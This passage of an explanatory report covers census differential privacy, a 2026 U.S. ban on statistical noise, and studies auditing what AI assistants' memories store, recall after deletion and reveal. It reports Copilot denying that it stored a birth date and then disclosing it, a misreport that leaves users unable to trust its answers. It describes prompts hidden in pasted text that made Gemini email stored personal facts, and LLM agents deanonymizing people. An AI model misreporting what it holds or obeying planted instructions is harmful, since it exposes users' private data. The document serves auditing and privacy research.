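| Average error as a share of a count of 3 | 33% | 333% |
| Average error as a share of a count of 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

At ε = 0.1, the noise makes a published count of 3 nearly useless but leaves a count of 30,000 as useful as before. The same noise therefore reduces accuracy far more for a village than for a city, and more for a small minority than for a large majority.

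Differential privacy also lets an office calculate a limit on the total privacy loss from several releases. If it publishes ten counts that each use ε = 0.1, the total is at most 1. Statisticians therefore refer to a privacy-loss budget, which an office divides among its tables. An attacker cannot increase the loss by doing calculations on the published numbers, even with faster computers or better software. The office can also publish its program and its value of ε, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret, and researchers can then allow for the noise in their own work.

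### How the 2020 census added noise

The 2020 census replaced swapping with a program called the TopDown algorithm. For the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts, it worked roughly as follows:

1. **Count people at every geographic level.** The levels are the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. At each level the program counts people by type of housing, voting age, Hispanic origin and race, which together allow 2,016 combinations.
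2. **Add noise to the counts.** The noise follows a bell curve limited to whole numbers, which gave more accurate results than the alternative the bureau had tried.
3. **Hold some totals fixed.** These get no noise. They are the population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters there, such as prisons and student halls. The number of people living in a given block does get noise.
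4. **Correct the counts from the top down.** Starting with the nation, the program finds whole numbers that are not negative, lie close to the noisy counts and agree with the fixed totals. It then does the same for the states, making them add up to the national figures, and continues down to the blocks.
5. **Write out a list of artificial people.** The list has one record per person, and the bureau produces its tables from it, so a number that appears in two tables is the same in both.

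To illustrate the corrections, suppose a state of 100 people has two counties with true populations of 97 and 3. Noise turns these into 95 and −1, which add up to 94. The program has to add six people to match the state total. The closest solution adds three to each county, giving 98 and 2.

The corrections also cause errors. At block level there are nearly 12 billion combinations of place and characteristics for about 331 million people, so at least 97% of the true counts are zero. If a program added Laplace noise with ε = 1 to each of these zeros and then replaced every negative result with zero, the average empty cell would gain half a person, and the country would gain almost 6 billion people. TopDown avoids this by making the counts for small areas add up to those for larger areas, but the extra people in empty cells then have to come out of fuller cells. Although the noise is as likely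 to raise a count as to lower it, the ban on negative numbers tends to raise the smallest counts and lower the larger ones.

The bureau measured its budget with a related parameter, ρ (rho), which suits bell-curve noise better than ε. The final setting for the redistricting data was ρ = 2.63. By the bureau's conversion, this corresponds to ε of about 18.2, with at most a one in ten billion chance that the limit fails. Since e^18.2 is about 80 million, the formal guarantee is very weak on its own. It describes the worst case, in which an attacker combines all the noisy counts. The bureau spread the budget across many tables and levels, and a table that received a hundredth of it would have a typical error of about 6 people in each count. The TopDown paper by Abowd and colleagues warns that no single value of ε sums up the protection.

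A committee of senior bureau officials set the privacy-loss budget, since the mathematics doesn't determine what it should be. The committee generally set a minimum level of accuracy first, then looked for the smallest privacy loss that would achieve it. It also had to divide the budget between users, because giving more to one left less for another. People who draw districts need accurate block counts and detailed race data, while the bureau's yearly population estimates require accurate county counts and detailed age data.

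### What the noise did to the data

The reconstruction team ran the 2020 system on the 2010 census to compare the methods on the same people. It also tried swapping 50% of all homes. The table gives the share of people for whom a record rebuilt from the tables matched their real answers on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

| Residents in the block | 2010 method | Swapping 50% of homes | 2020 noise |
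|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74% | 53% | 8% |
| 50–99 | 93% | 60% | 27% |
| 250–499 | 91% | 68% | 53% |
| 1,000 or more | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| All blocks | 92% | 63% | 37% |

A low figure means that people can stay hidden more easily, but also that a single block is harder to study. The noise had the largest effect in the smallest blocks, where people most need protection.

It also protected the 3.4 million people who stood out, cutting the attacker's accuracy for them from 95% to 22%, almost the same as guessing at random in proportion to the block's make-up. Swapping 50% of homes still left the attacker right more than three-quarters of the time. Swapping 5% left accuracy at 97% or more, slightly higher than under the real 2010 method, because the experiment, unlike the 2010 method, did not swap homes in small blocks more often.

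The damage shrinks quickly when users add blocks together, because errors in different blocks partly cancel out. If 10,000 blocks had independent errors of about 5 people each, the error in their total would be about 500, not 50,000. For comparison, a congressional district has roughly 760,000 residents. TopDown also measures counties and tracts directly instead of relying only on the sum of their blocks. In a 2021 study for the bureau, Wright and Irimata found the redistricting data good enough for drawing districts and for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in elections. Christ and colleagues found in 2022 that noise could work as well as swapping for redistricting while protecting people better, and that swapping placed more of the privacy burden on minorities.

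Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) recounts that early tests alarmed many users and that Republican officials in Alabama sued unsuccessfully to block the new system. States used the data anyway, and voting districts across the country are now based on noisy block counts.

### The dispute over whether the noise was necessary

Ruggles and Van Riper argued in 2022 that the bureau's attack was little better than chance. They reasoned that if an attacker could do as well by guessing, the published tables had not exposed anyone, and the bureau was damaging its data to fix a problem that did not exist. The bureau's own figures support them for the population as a whole, where always guessing the majority group was more accurate than the attack. Abowd and colleagues reply that averages obscure the risk to some people, because a method that always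 guesses the majority is almost always wrong about a minority. They also say that Ruggles and Van Riper inflated their match rates by letting one kind of record match many people.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer questioned the reconstruction itself, arguing that many different lists of people might fit the same tables, in which case an attacker could not know which was true. This is a good objection to reconstruction attacks in general. For the 2010 census, calculating how far two such lists can differ resolves the objection in 70% of blocks and leaves some doubt in the rest.

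Kenny and colleagues tested a trial version of the noise in 2021 and found that it undercounted people in racially mixed precincts and made it harder to draw districts with equal populations. They also showed that analysts could still predict a person's race from the noisy data, and so questioned how much privacy the noise provided. The bureau answered that such predictions come from facts about a neighbourhood and would work equally well if the person had never filled in the census. It increased the privacy budget before the final release, which reduced the errors and suggests that the complaints about accuracy were partly justified.

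The bureau has the stronger case that the 2010 tables exposed people. Whether that exposure justified the loss of accuracy is harder to settle, because it depends on how much harm follows when a stranger learns someone's race from a census table, and none of these studies measured that. The harm would be greater for a fact that neighbours cannot see, so a company counting users who have asked about HIV should accept more error than a census office counting people by race.

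### The ban of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise "for any statistical product". Its short order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes "coarsening" the preferred method, which means rounding numbers, grouping them or giving ranges. It allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would badly damage a product.

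The stated aim of the Commerce Department's order banning noise in statistics is to give the public accurate and objective information, but the order includes no figures on the errors that noise had caused. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says people had worried that noise was making the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The bureau reads the ban as also covering record swapping and synthetic data, so it cannot return to the method it used in 2010. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census.

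The order took effect the day it was issued, without public comment (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*, 2026). At a statisticians' conference in August, audience members complained that it had also bypassed the expert review such a change would normally receive (The Census Project, *STANDARD DEVIATIONS*, 2026). APDU (2026), an association of public data users, called the permitted methods two of the oldest and crudest available.

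The order did not repeal the law that requires the bureau to keep answers confidential, so if the bureau can no longer blur small numbers, it has to merge them into larger ones or withhold them. It expects to publish less detail for small areas and small population groups, where the risk to individuals is greatest. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials at the August conference conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that they also said they were not discontinuing any products. Both statements can be true, since the bureau can keep publishing a table with fewer rows.

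Redistricting is the hardest case because it needs counts for individual blocks. The reconstruction team concluded that the available alternatives to noise would either fail to protect people or make the data too poor for drawing districts. Nobody has yet shown how the 2030 census will avoid this problem. The bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027.

The early effects have been mild. The first release of the American Community Survey under the new rules came out on 29 October 2026, several weeks late. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (CTData, 2026) reports that a review of a sample of its tables found no conclusive evidence of missing data. But that release mostly covers places with at least 65,000 residents, where the ban should matter least. The survey's five-year estimates will be a better test because they cover much smaller places. The Census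 Bureau (2026) said on 4 December that it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. It expects to finish moving the survey to permitted methods by 2029.

Some data may even improve for its users. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes statistics on companies, was about to start adding noise to its data but switched to grouping and rounding instead. It says the updated method lets it publish more than before.

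For anyone designing a memory system, the most important fact about the ban is that a single order from a superior stopped the use of differential privacy in new products. It did so even though the proof behind the method is as sound as it was in 2020 and applying it had taken years of engineering. Managers at an AI company could switch off the noise in their own statistics with less formality and no public notice.

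Readers cannot remove the noise from tables the bureau has already published, but the bureau still holds the exact answers and could publish a more revealing version later. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to challenge the noise and force the release of new 2020 results. The group refiled the case after a court ruled that it had sued too late. Noise protects people only from those who see just the published tables, and only until whoever holds the originals releases them.

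### Facts about groups

Differential privacy hides individuals but not facts about groups. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the 20,463 people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, were White. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can guess that she is White and will probably be right. The guess would be just as good if she had never returned her census form, so the published figure does not breach her privacy as differential privacy defines it. Abowd and colleagues argue that a statistical office should not try to prevent such inferences, because the purpose of a census is to learn about groups.

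Accurate counts of a persecuted group can endanger its members, even with noise added. If 400 people of Japanese ancestry had lived in a census tract in 1942, Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would have changed the published count by about 10 on average, and by 50 or more less than 1% of the time. The army could still have used that count to decide where to send soldiers. Even a block map could have remained useful to it, because with ε = 1, a count of eleven people would have been off by 3 or more only one time in twenty.

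Only very heavy noise would have hidden a community of 400 on the block map. Otherwise, the bureau could have protected that community only by not publishing the table or not asking about race. Similarly, a company's count of the users in each district who seem to fast during Ramadan could satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0.1 and still show an official which district to search first.

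## Auditing what a memory store holds and reveals

Noise in published totals does nothing to protect the profiles behind them. Anyone responsible for those profiles needs to know what they contain, how much of it users can see and whether deletion removes it. Help pages describe how a memory should behave, so an auditor has to find out how it does behave, roughly as follows:

1. List every place where user data rests. For an assistant, the list includes saved entries, generated summaries, transcripts and their search indexes, uploaded files, connected mailboxes, logs, backups and contractors' copies.
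2. Open accounts for invented people and tell the assistant known facts about them, unusual enough that a lucky guess is unlikely. Open matching accounts that never receive the facts, to measure how often the assistant gets them right anyway.
3. Record what the user can see in the settings. Then ask the assistant what it remembers, first in general and then fact by fact.
4. Delete everything with the controls that users have, wait, and ask again. Repeat the test after the operator's longest stated retention period, which for ChatGPT's logs of deleted entries is 30 days.
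5. Give a whole profile to a capable model to see what it can infer beyond the stored facts, and estimate how many people fit the combination.

The operator's staff can check each step against the databases. Outsiders can't complete the first step, and they depend on the assistant's replies or on data that users donate for the others.

### What donated ChatGPT data contained

The GDPR, the European data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines copies that 80 ChatGPT users obtained and donated. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them, and the files showed which message came just before each entry.

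Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries without a detected request. The word search could have missed some requests, since the trigger words the paper lists are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, 95%, for 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings.

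| Content | Share of the 2,050 entries | Share of the 65 users |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Special categories, such as health, religion or sexuality | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content, such as wishes, plans or feelings | 52% | 97% |

A rare kind of entry can affect most users, because each user has many entries. Health was the most common special category. At the time, OpenAI stated on its help page that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

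A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the entries into these groups. When two researchers checked 100 entries for personal data and special categories, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time. That 26% disagreement is nearly as large as the share of entries labelled personal (28%) and far larger than the share labelled special (7%), so both shares are rough and could be too high or too low. The psychological labels matched human judgement 93% of the time, but that group is very broad. Nearly three-quarters of its entries record a "desire", which the researchers defined to include ordinary preferences.

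The sample is also small and unusual. The donors were recruited through a paid research platform, each had held at least 100 conversations, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. People with the most to hide may not have volunteered. The study also covers only saved entries, so it misses whatever OpenAI's dreaming process compiles.

Most entries were faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user and another 14% as following logically. It classified the remaining 9% as having weak support or none, although some of those may have come from uploaded files it did not have access to. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT also stored passing symptoms as lasting traits. When a user asked about a cough, it recorded that the user "experiences a persistent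 dry cough".

*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, by Garimella, examined 12,112 entries, apparently from the same 766 users. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Others included a database password and a list of six medicines with doses. More than a quarter of the users had entries that identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Garimella had GPT-5 label the entries and calls the work a first pass, so these proportions are less certain than the examples.

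### Facts that users could not see

Donated files can't show what an assistant is able to recall. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested recall in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two users and gave each 83 kinds of personal fact, from favourite food to passport number, choosing rare but plausible values.

The team fed these facts to free accounts in two ways. In one, the user mentioned them in ordinary chats while asking for help with something else. In the other, the user pasted in an email or document containing the facts and phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The team questioned each assistant with its full memory, again after deleting the chats but keeping the memory, and again after deleting both. Some questions were direct, and others were adversarial, worded to draw out facts that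 an assistant might withhold. The study took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

The table gives the share of the 83 facts that the team found after ordinary chats, with the chats deleted and the memory kept.

| Assistant | Visible in settings | Recalled when asked fact by fact | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 31 |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 35 |
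| Claude | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 10 |
| Average | 21% | 42% | 21 |

On average, users could see only half as many facts as the assistants could recall. Gemini and Copilot widened the average gap because they displayed no entries, though the Memory summary Google added in November may have narrowed Gemini's gap. ChatGPT's gap is more worrying in one respect, because a user who reads a long list of entries may assume it is complete.

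Claude's list was also incomplete, despite its gap of zero, because the facts it displayed differed in part from the facts it recalled. When the team combined every observation, it found 31% of the facts, so about 6% had appeared only in Claude's replies.

Asking "What do you remember about me?" was a poor test, bringing out 31% of the facts from ChatGPT and 6% from Claude, fewer than each settings page displayed. A denial was also weak evidence, since Copilot replied that it had no birth date stored, then gave the date in response to an adversarial prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* quotes OpenAI as advising users to chat with the model if they want more detail than the memory summary gives. They will probably learn more by asking about one fact at a time.

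Most of the assistants stored more from pasted text than from ordinary chats. The overall share of facts stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from ordinary chats, but it stored half of those in pasted text. Someone who pastes a colleague's email that says "remember my new number" may add to a profile without meaning to.

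### Recall after deletion

The team deleted the chats and the memory entries, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the share of direct questions that still produced the right fact. "Before" refers to the test run after the chats were deleted but while the memory entries remained.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
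|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

Recall after deletion was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude, averaged over direct and adversarial questions and both ways of supplying the facts. ChatGPT could still report that one invented user was estranged from their parents, had ulcerative colitis and had received approval for a work visa.

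Oddly, deletion barely changed Copilot's recall after ordinary chats but almost eliminated it after pasted text. Perhaps one deletion took longer than 48 hours to reach every copy, or Microsoft changed the product between the tests. The study's results fit either explanation, and a further test a month later would have helped distinguish them.

For ChatGPT, the team deleted all chats and all saved memories. The steps it lists do not mention the newer memory summary, which may have kept some of the facts. If so, the fault is technically different from a failed deletion, but the user would still have a profile after pressing "delete all".

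Auditors can also spoil this test. If an assistant reveals a deleted fact, the reply becomes part of a new chat, and the memory software may save the fact again. Auditors should therefore clear the account between questions or use a fresh copy for each one.

### Guesses and judging errors

Jarin and colleagues don't mention testing control accounts that were never given the facts, so correct guesses could explain part of the result. They counted a fact as stored if it came up at least once, although a single direct question to ChatGPT succeeded only 35% of the time. Repeating a question makes a correct guess more likely. An assistant that picked at random between two answers would be right at least once in three tries 88% of the time.

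Most of the facts were much harder to guess than that, and the emptied accounts provide a partial control. After ordinary chats and a full deletion, Gemini answered none of the direct questions correctly and Claude answered 0.6% of them correctly. The team used the same kinds of question and the same judging method as before, so guessing probably added little to the earlier results for those two products. Other assistants may guess more readily, but they are unlikely to guess a rare illness or a break with one's parents.

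This objection applies more to adversarial prompts because some of them press for an immediate answer. After deletion, Gemini scored 2.9% on adversarial prompts and zero on direct questions.

A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each reply contained the right fact. It agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 replies. If all its errors had counted misses as successes, they would have added about one percentage point, which could account for Claude's 0.6% but not for ChatGPT's 26.7%.

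Inference is a more plausible source of extra successes. An assistant that retains a ZIP code can work out the state, and the study would count both as recalled. The user's exposure is the same as if both were stored, but an engineer trying to fix the problem would find only one entry to delete.

The percentages also come only from free accounts, used by two fictional people who disclosed a great deal in a short time, so they don't measure how much an assistant remembers about a typical user. They do show that in mid-2026, users of several products could not rely on the settings page to show what was remembered or on the delete button to remove it.

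### Facts that left in an email

Stored facts can also leave the operator's servers when an assistant acts for its user. Jarin and colleagues tested this only with Gemini, because the other four assistants did not send emails on their own during the study. They used prompts that an attacker could hide in text the user pastes in. They counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the received email but not in the current conversation, since memory was then its only likely source.

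The leak rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once. The leaked facts included a home address, a mother's maiden name, a student immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked much less often, at about 10%, so a filter that blocks strings of digits would have stopped few of the leaks that could do the most harm.

The demonstration took place under conditions that favoured the attacker, with all memory switched on, so it does not measure how often such leaks happen. An audit should include this attack for any assistant that can send messages or share files, because neither the user nor the operator can delete the recipient's copy of an email once it has arrived.

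### Facts that users never stated

An audit that looks only for planted facts will miss what a model can infer from everything else. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured this with the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to infer each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

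The answers were scored from 0 to 1 using F1, which falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly places others in it. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always naming the largest group. When the model got country or gender right, it usually needed only the first 5% of a history. Country was partly an easy test, since most Brazilians write in Portuguese. A current model would probably do better on all three.

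The team also had 212 Indian users' answers to a longer survey. Using their ChatGPT histories, the model scored 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. The religion score is hard to interpret, because a model can easily score high if most of the sample shares one religion. The model scored higher for religion, at 0.83, when it used YouTube searches, so an assistant connected to other accounts may expose more than its own chats do.

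The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it classified nearly half of the women as men. It placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) also found that inferences about family composition and current residence were less accurate than those about many other attributes. An attribute search that relied on such inferences would therefore make more mistakes about some groups than about others.

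An auditor can run the same test on a memory store by removing every entry that states a sensitive attribute and asking a strong model to infer the attribute from the remaining entries. If the model does much better than a guess based on the population, filtering out sensitive entries does not protect that attribute.

### From unnamed text to a name

Removing the account name from a profile does not make it anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. An AI agent with web search correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

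Those users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The team's smaller test used data closer to a chat history, transcripts of interviews in which an AI had asked scientists about their work. Some identifying details had already been removed. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, named 2 wrongly and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves because they had no list of the right answers.

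Identification gets easier as facts accumulate. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of Reddit film fans into two sets and tried to match each user across them. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, the method found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A model can now identify some people from a single text they wrote. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 confidential reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Without web access or a list of candidates, it named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in a year.

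This attack works on people whose public writing was probably in the model's training data. Another model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unknown to it. Most users of an assistant have published little, so their transcripts are safer from this attack, though a web search or a match with a second database could still identify them. Short entries in the assistant's own words also hide a user's writing style, but Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI is only a partial defence because clues in the content remain.

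### How few facts single out one person

Lermen and colleagues cite a well-known finding by Sweeney that ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. An auditor can make a rough estimate of the same kind for a stored profile. Suppose an unnamed profile describes a woman of 34 who works as a nurse and has type 1 diabetes, in a city of one million people. Women of 34 make up 0.8% of residents, nurses 2% and people with type 1 diabetes 0.5%. The expected number of matches is

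1,000,000 × 0.008 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.8

The expected number of 0.8 applies before anyone knows that such a woman exists. The profile shows that she does, so 0.8 is now roughly the expected number of *other* people who fit. If such matches occur at random, there is a 45% chance, or e^(−0.8), that no one else fits. Someone who found everyone who fits and picked one at random would have about a 69% chance of picking her.

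The calculation wrongly assumes that the three facts are independent, meaning that having one makes the others neither more nor less likely. The 2% is the share of nurses among all residents, including children and pensioners, but nursing is more common among women of working age. If 6% of the city's 34-year-old women are nurses, the expected number of others rises to 2.4, and the chance that she is the only match falls to 9%. In that case, assuming independence made her look easier to identify than she is. When facts seldom occur together, the same assumption makes a person look harder to identify than they are. If nurses were half as likely as other people to have type 1 diabetes, the expected number would fall from 2.4 to 1.2.

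A real count for a combination, such as nurses by age and sex, is better than multiplying separate shares, if an auditor can find one. But one more fact about the person can easily change the result more than this correction does. If the profile also reveals that Mira lives in a district with a twentieth of the city's people, the expected number of other matches falls from 2.4 to 0.12, and the chance that she is the only match rises to 89%. Her actual profile is even more specific, because it includes her street.

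The right population to count depends on what the misuser already knows. Someone who has an unnamed profile and wants to find the woman must search the whole city. To find her profile in a stolen database, a former partner who knows her age, job and illness need only search the assistant's users. If one resident in five uses the assistant, the 2.4 other matches in the city become about 0.5 in the database, and the chance that only her profile fits is 62%, even without using her district.

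## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

An operator can't lose, sell or hand over a fact it never stored, which is why the Dutch authorities removed religion from their population register after the Second World War. An assistant's memory software similarly selects which facts to store after every conversation, and the operator must decide how long to keep each entry. Lawyers call storing only what is needed "data minimisation" and keeping it only as long as it is needed "storage limitation".

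### Four rules for writing entries

Suppose a user writes, "I found out on Tuesday that I have coeliac disease, so I need new ideas for lunch." Gluten damages the gut of someone with this disease. The software could follow any of four rules.

| Rule | Entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record nothing unless asked | None | The user has to repeat the restriction next week |
| Block listed categories | None, if the filter recognises a diagnosis | "Has stopped buying bread" may get through |
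| Store a coarser value | "Has a dietary restriction" | Too vague to plan a meal |
| Store an instruction without its reason | "Suggest meals without gluten" | The instruction hints at the reason |

Recording only on request would shrink most profiles drastically. It would have left about 84 of the 2,050 ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues examined. But users would have to know in advance what will be useful, and many don't know how memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China who wanted to give explicit consent whenever an assistant creates a memory. Some believed that an assistant remembers nothing after a conversation ends, so they would have no reason to object to an entry. The software could instead propose entries for the user to approve. At 25 entries a month, the user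 would face nearly one question a day, and many people would soon approve entries without reading them.

A category filter catches what users say outright but often misses what they imply. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, gave each one 24 personal attributes from a real US census survey record, and had each hold 80 conversations with an assistant. A model then tried to infer the attributes from the assistant's notes and got 59% right, averaged over four assistants. When a filter made users rephrase any message that stated or confirmed an attribute, the model still got 54% right. A stricter filter, which had access to the true answers and also rejected messages that only narrowed them down, reduced this to 48%. The model probably got some answers right by guessing what is common, such as having health insurance, which most Americans do.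 But a real filter wouldn't have access to the true answers, so it would miss more than the strict one did.

Filters also depend on somebody listing the right categories. The GDPR's special categories don't include home addresses, yet ICE wanted addresses from the IRS. If a new category becomes dangerous, the operator can add it to the filter, but this doesn't remove entries already stored. Removing them requires searching every profile for that attribute. If the operator has to run such a search, the software should delete matching entries one profile at a time and keep no list of the users affected.

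Coarser values make people harder to single out. In the earlier example of a 34-year-old nurse with type 1 diabetes, the expected number of other matching women in the city was about 2.4. If the profile gives her age only as "30 to 39", that number rises to about 24, and she is almost certainly not the only match. But if the profile also names her district, which has a twentieth of the city's people, the number falls to 1.2 and the chance that she is the only match rises to 30%. Coarse values can also become precise over time. If the software changes "30 to 39" to "40 to 49" on her birthday and keeps the date of the change, it has recorded her date of birth.

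Storing an instruction without its reason often preserves most of the benefit. An assistant can plan lunches without knowing about a diagnosis. But the reason sometimes affects the right answer. Someone who avoids gluten by preference can eat chips from a shared fryer, while someone with coeliac disease should not. The software could store "avoid even traces of gluten", but that makes the disease easier to guess. Other instructions, such as "never suggest pork or wine", reveal about as much as the reason would.

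For Mira, the best choice may be to drop the dates. The note "Sometimes wants very early breakfasts" is enough for the assistant to help when she asks again, and it leaves out the yearly shift in timing that points to Ramadan. But without the dates, the assistant can't offer the recipes before she asks.

### What less memory costs and gains

Recording less can improve answers, because models often use memories when they shouldn't. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a question and about ten remembered facts. In 200 cases, the facts came from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, they included a belief or self-image that should not have affected the answer. In the remaining 100, the model needed the memory to answer the question.

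Unrelated facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases, and it deferred to the user's beliefs in nearly 98%. It failed to use helpful memories properly in 16.5% of cases. When the team paired each question with memories from a different case, distortions from unrelated facts fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which suggests that the specific memories caused most of them.

These rates are a poor guide to how often memory distorts replies in ordinary chats, because the team searched for cases that made models fail and counted a distortion if it appeared in any of three replies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and in the best of them, GPT-5.2, unrelated facts distorted replies in only 4% of cases. The comparison between ways of selecting memories is more useful to a designer.

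| Memories given to the model | Distorted by unrelated facts | Deferred to beliefs | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only those worded much like the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those chosen by a second model | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The strictest selection removed nearly all the distortion and nearly all the benefit. Selecting from memories already stored also does not shrink the profile, so it does not protect users if the profile leaks. An operator could reduce both the distortion and the harm from a leak by not recording users' opinions and descriptions of their own character, which seldom help with tasks like a recipe or a spreadsheet.

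Software is still bad at predicting what will be useful. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 people who used an assistant for long projects, such as planning a honeymoon, and for one-off questions. The memory could hold 200 entries. When the software was told which conversations belonged to projects and skipped the rest, it retained more of the important facts and answered more questions correctly than when it stored everything. When it had to identify those conversations itself, even the best method was only slightly better than storing everything. One version missed 12% of the conversations worth keeping and stored 28% of the others. With a different model, it missed only 2% but stored 65% of the others. It also kept filing conversations under a project after the project had ended. The paper suggests that future systems let users review entries before they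 are stored.

### Rewording a question before the assistant sees it

Another approach is to remove the personal part of a question. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users about what an assistant might record and suggests more neutral wording. For example, it would suggest changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

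The team reported that 94.4% of the reworded questions revealed less about the user. That is 34 of about 36 questions, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. GPT-4o judged each pair by choosing the wording that tied the user less closely to personal actions. This test is easy to pass because a reworded question can reveal less than the original and still reveal a lot. The comparison also doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have saved an entry anyway. Even a neutrally worded question about quitting cannabis remains in the user's chat history.

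Rewording the questions made the answers somewhat less useful. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, answers to the original questions without their earlier context scored 0.79 against the original answers. Answers to reworded questions scored 0.57 or 0.63, depending on how the team had adapted the model. Human reviewers were more positive, judging that about nine in ten rewordings preserved the usefulness. The tool protects users from the operator only if it runs on their own devices, because otherwise the operator also receives the original question.

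### How memory draws out further disclosure

Memory also changes what people say next. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiment, the software wrote a summary after every conversation, but only half of the assistants could read earlier summaries while chatting. The records from the assistants that could read them revealed more, with 59% of attributes inferred correctly compared with 53% for the others. The gap generally widened as conversations accumulated.

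The assistants' replies prompted the extra disclosure. At the start of a conversation, users revealed attributes at about the same rate whether or not the assistant had memory. After the assistant had replied, 18.5% of messages to assistants with memory gave an exact value, compared with 12.1% for those without. For example, an assistant might say "since you work changing shifts", and the user would agree and add that the next shift was a night shift. The new detail went into the summary, so the assistant could mention it later. When the researchers removed such remarks from the replies, later disclosure fell by about twice as much as they had predicted from the effect on the next message alone.

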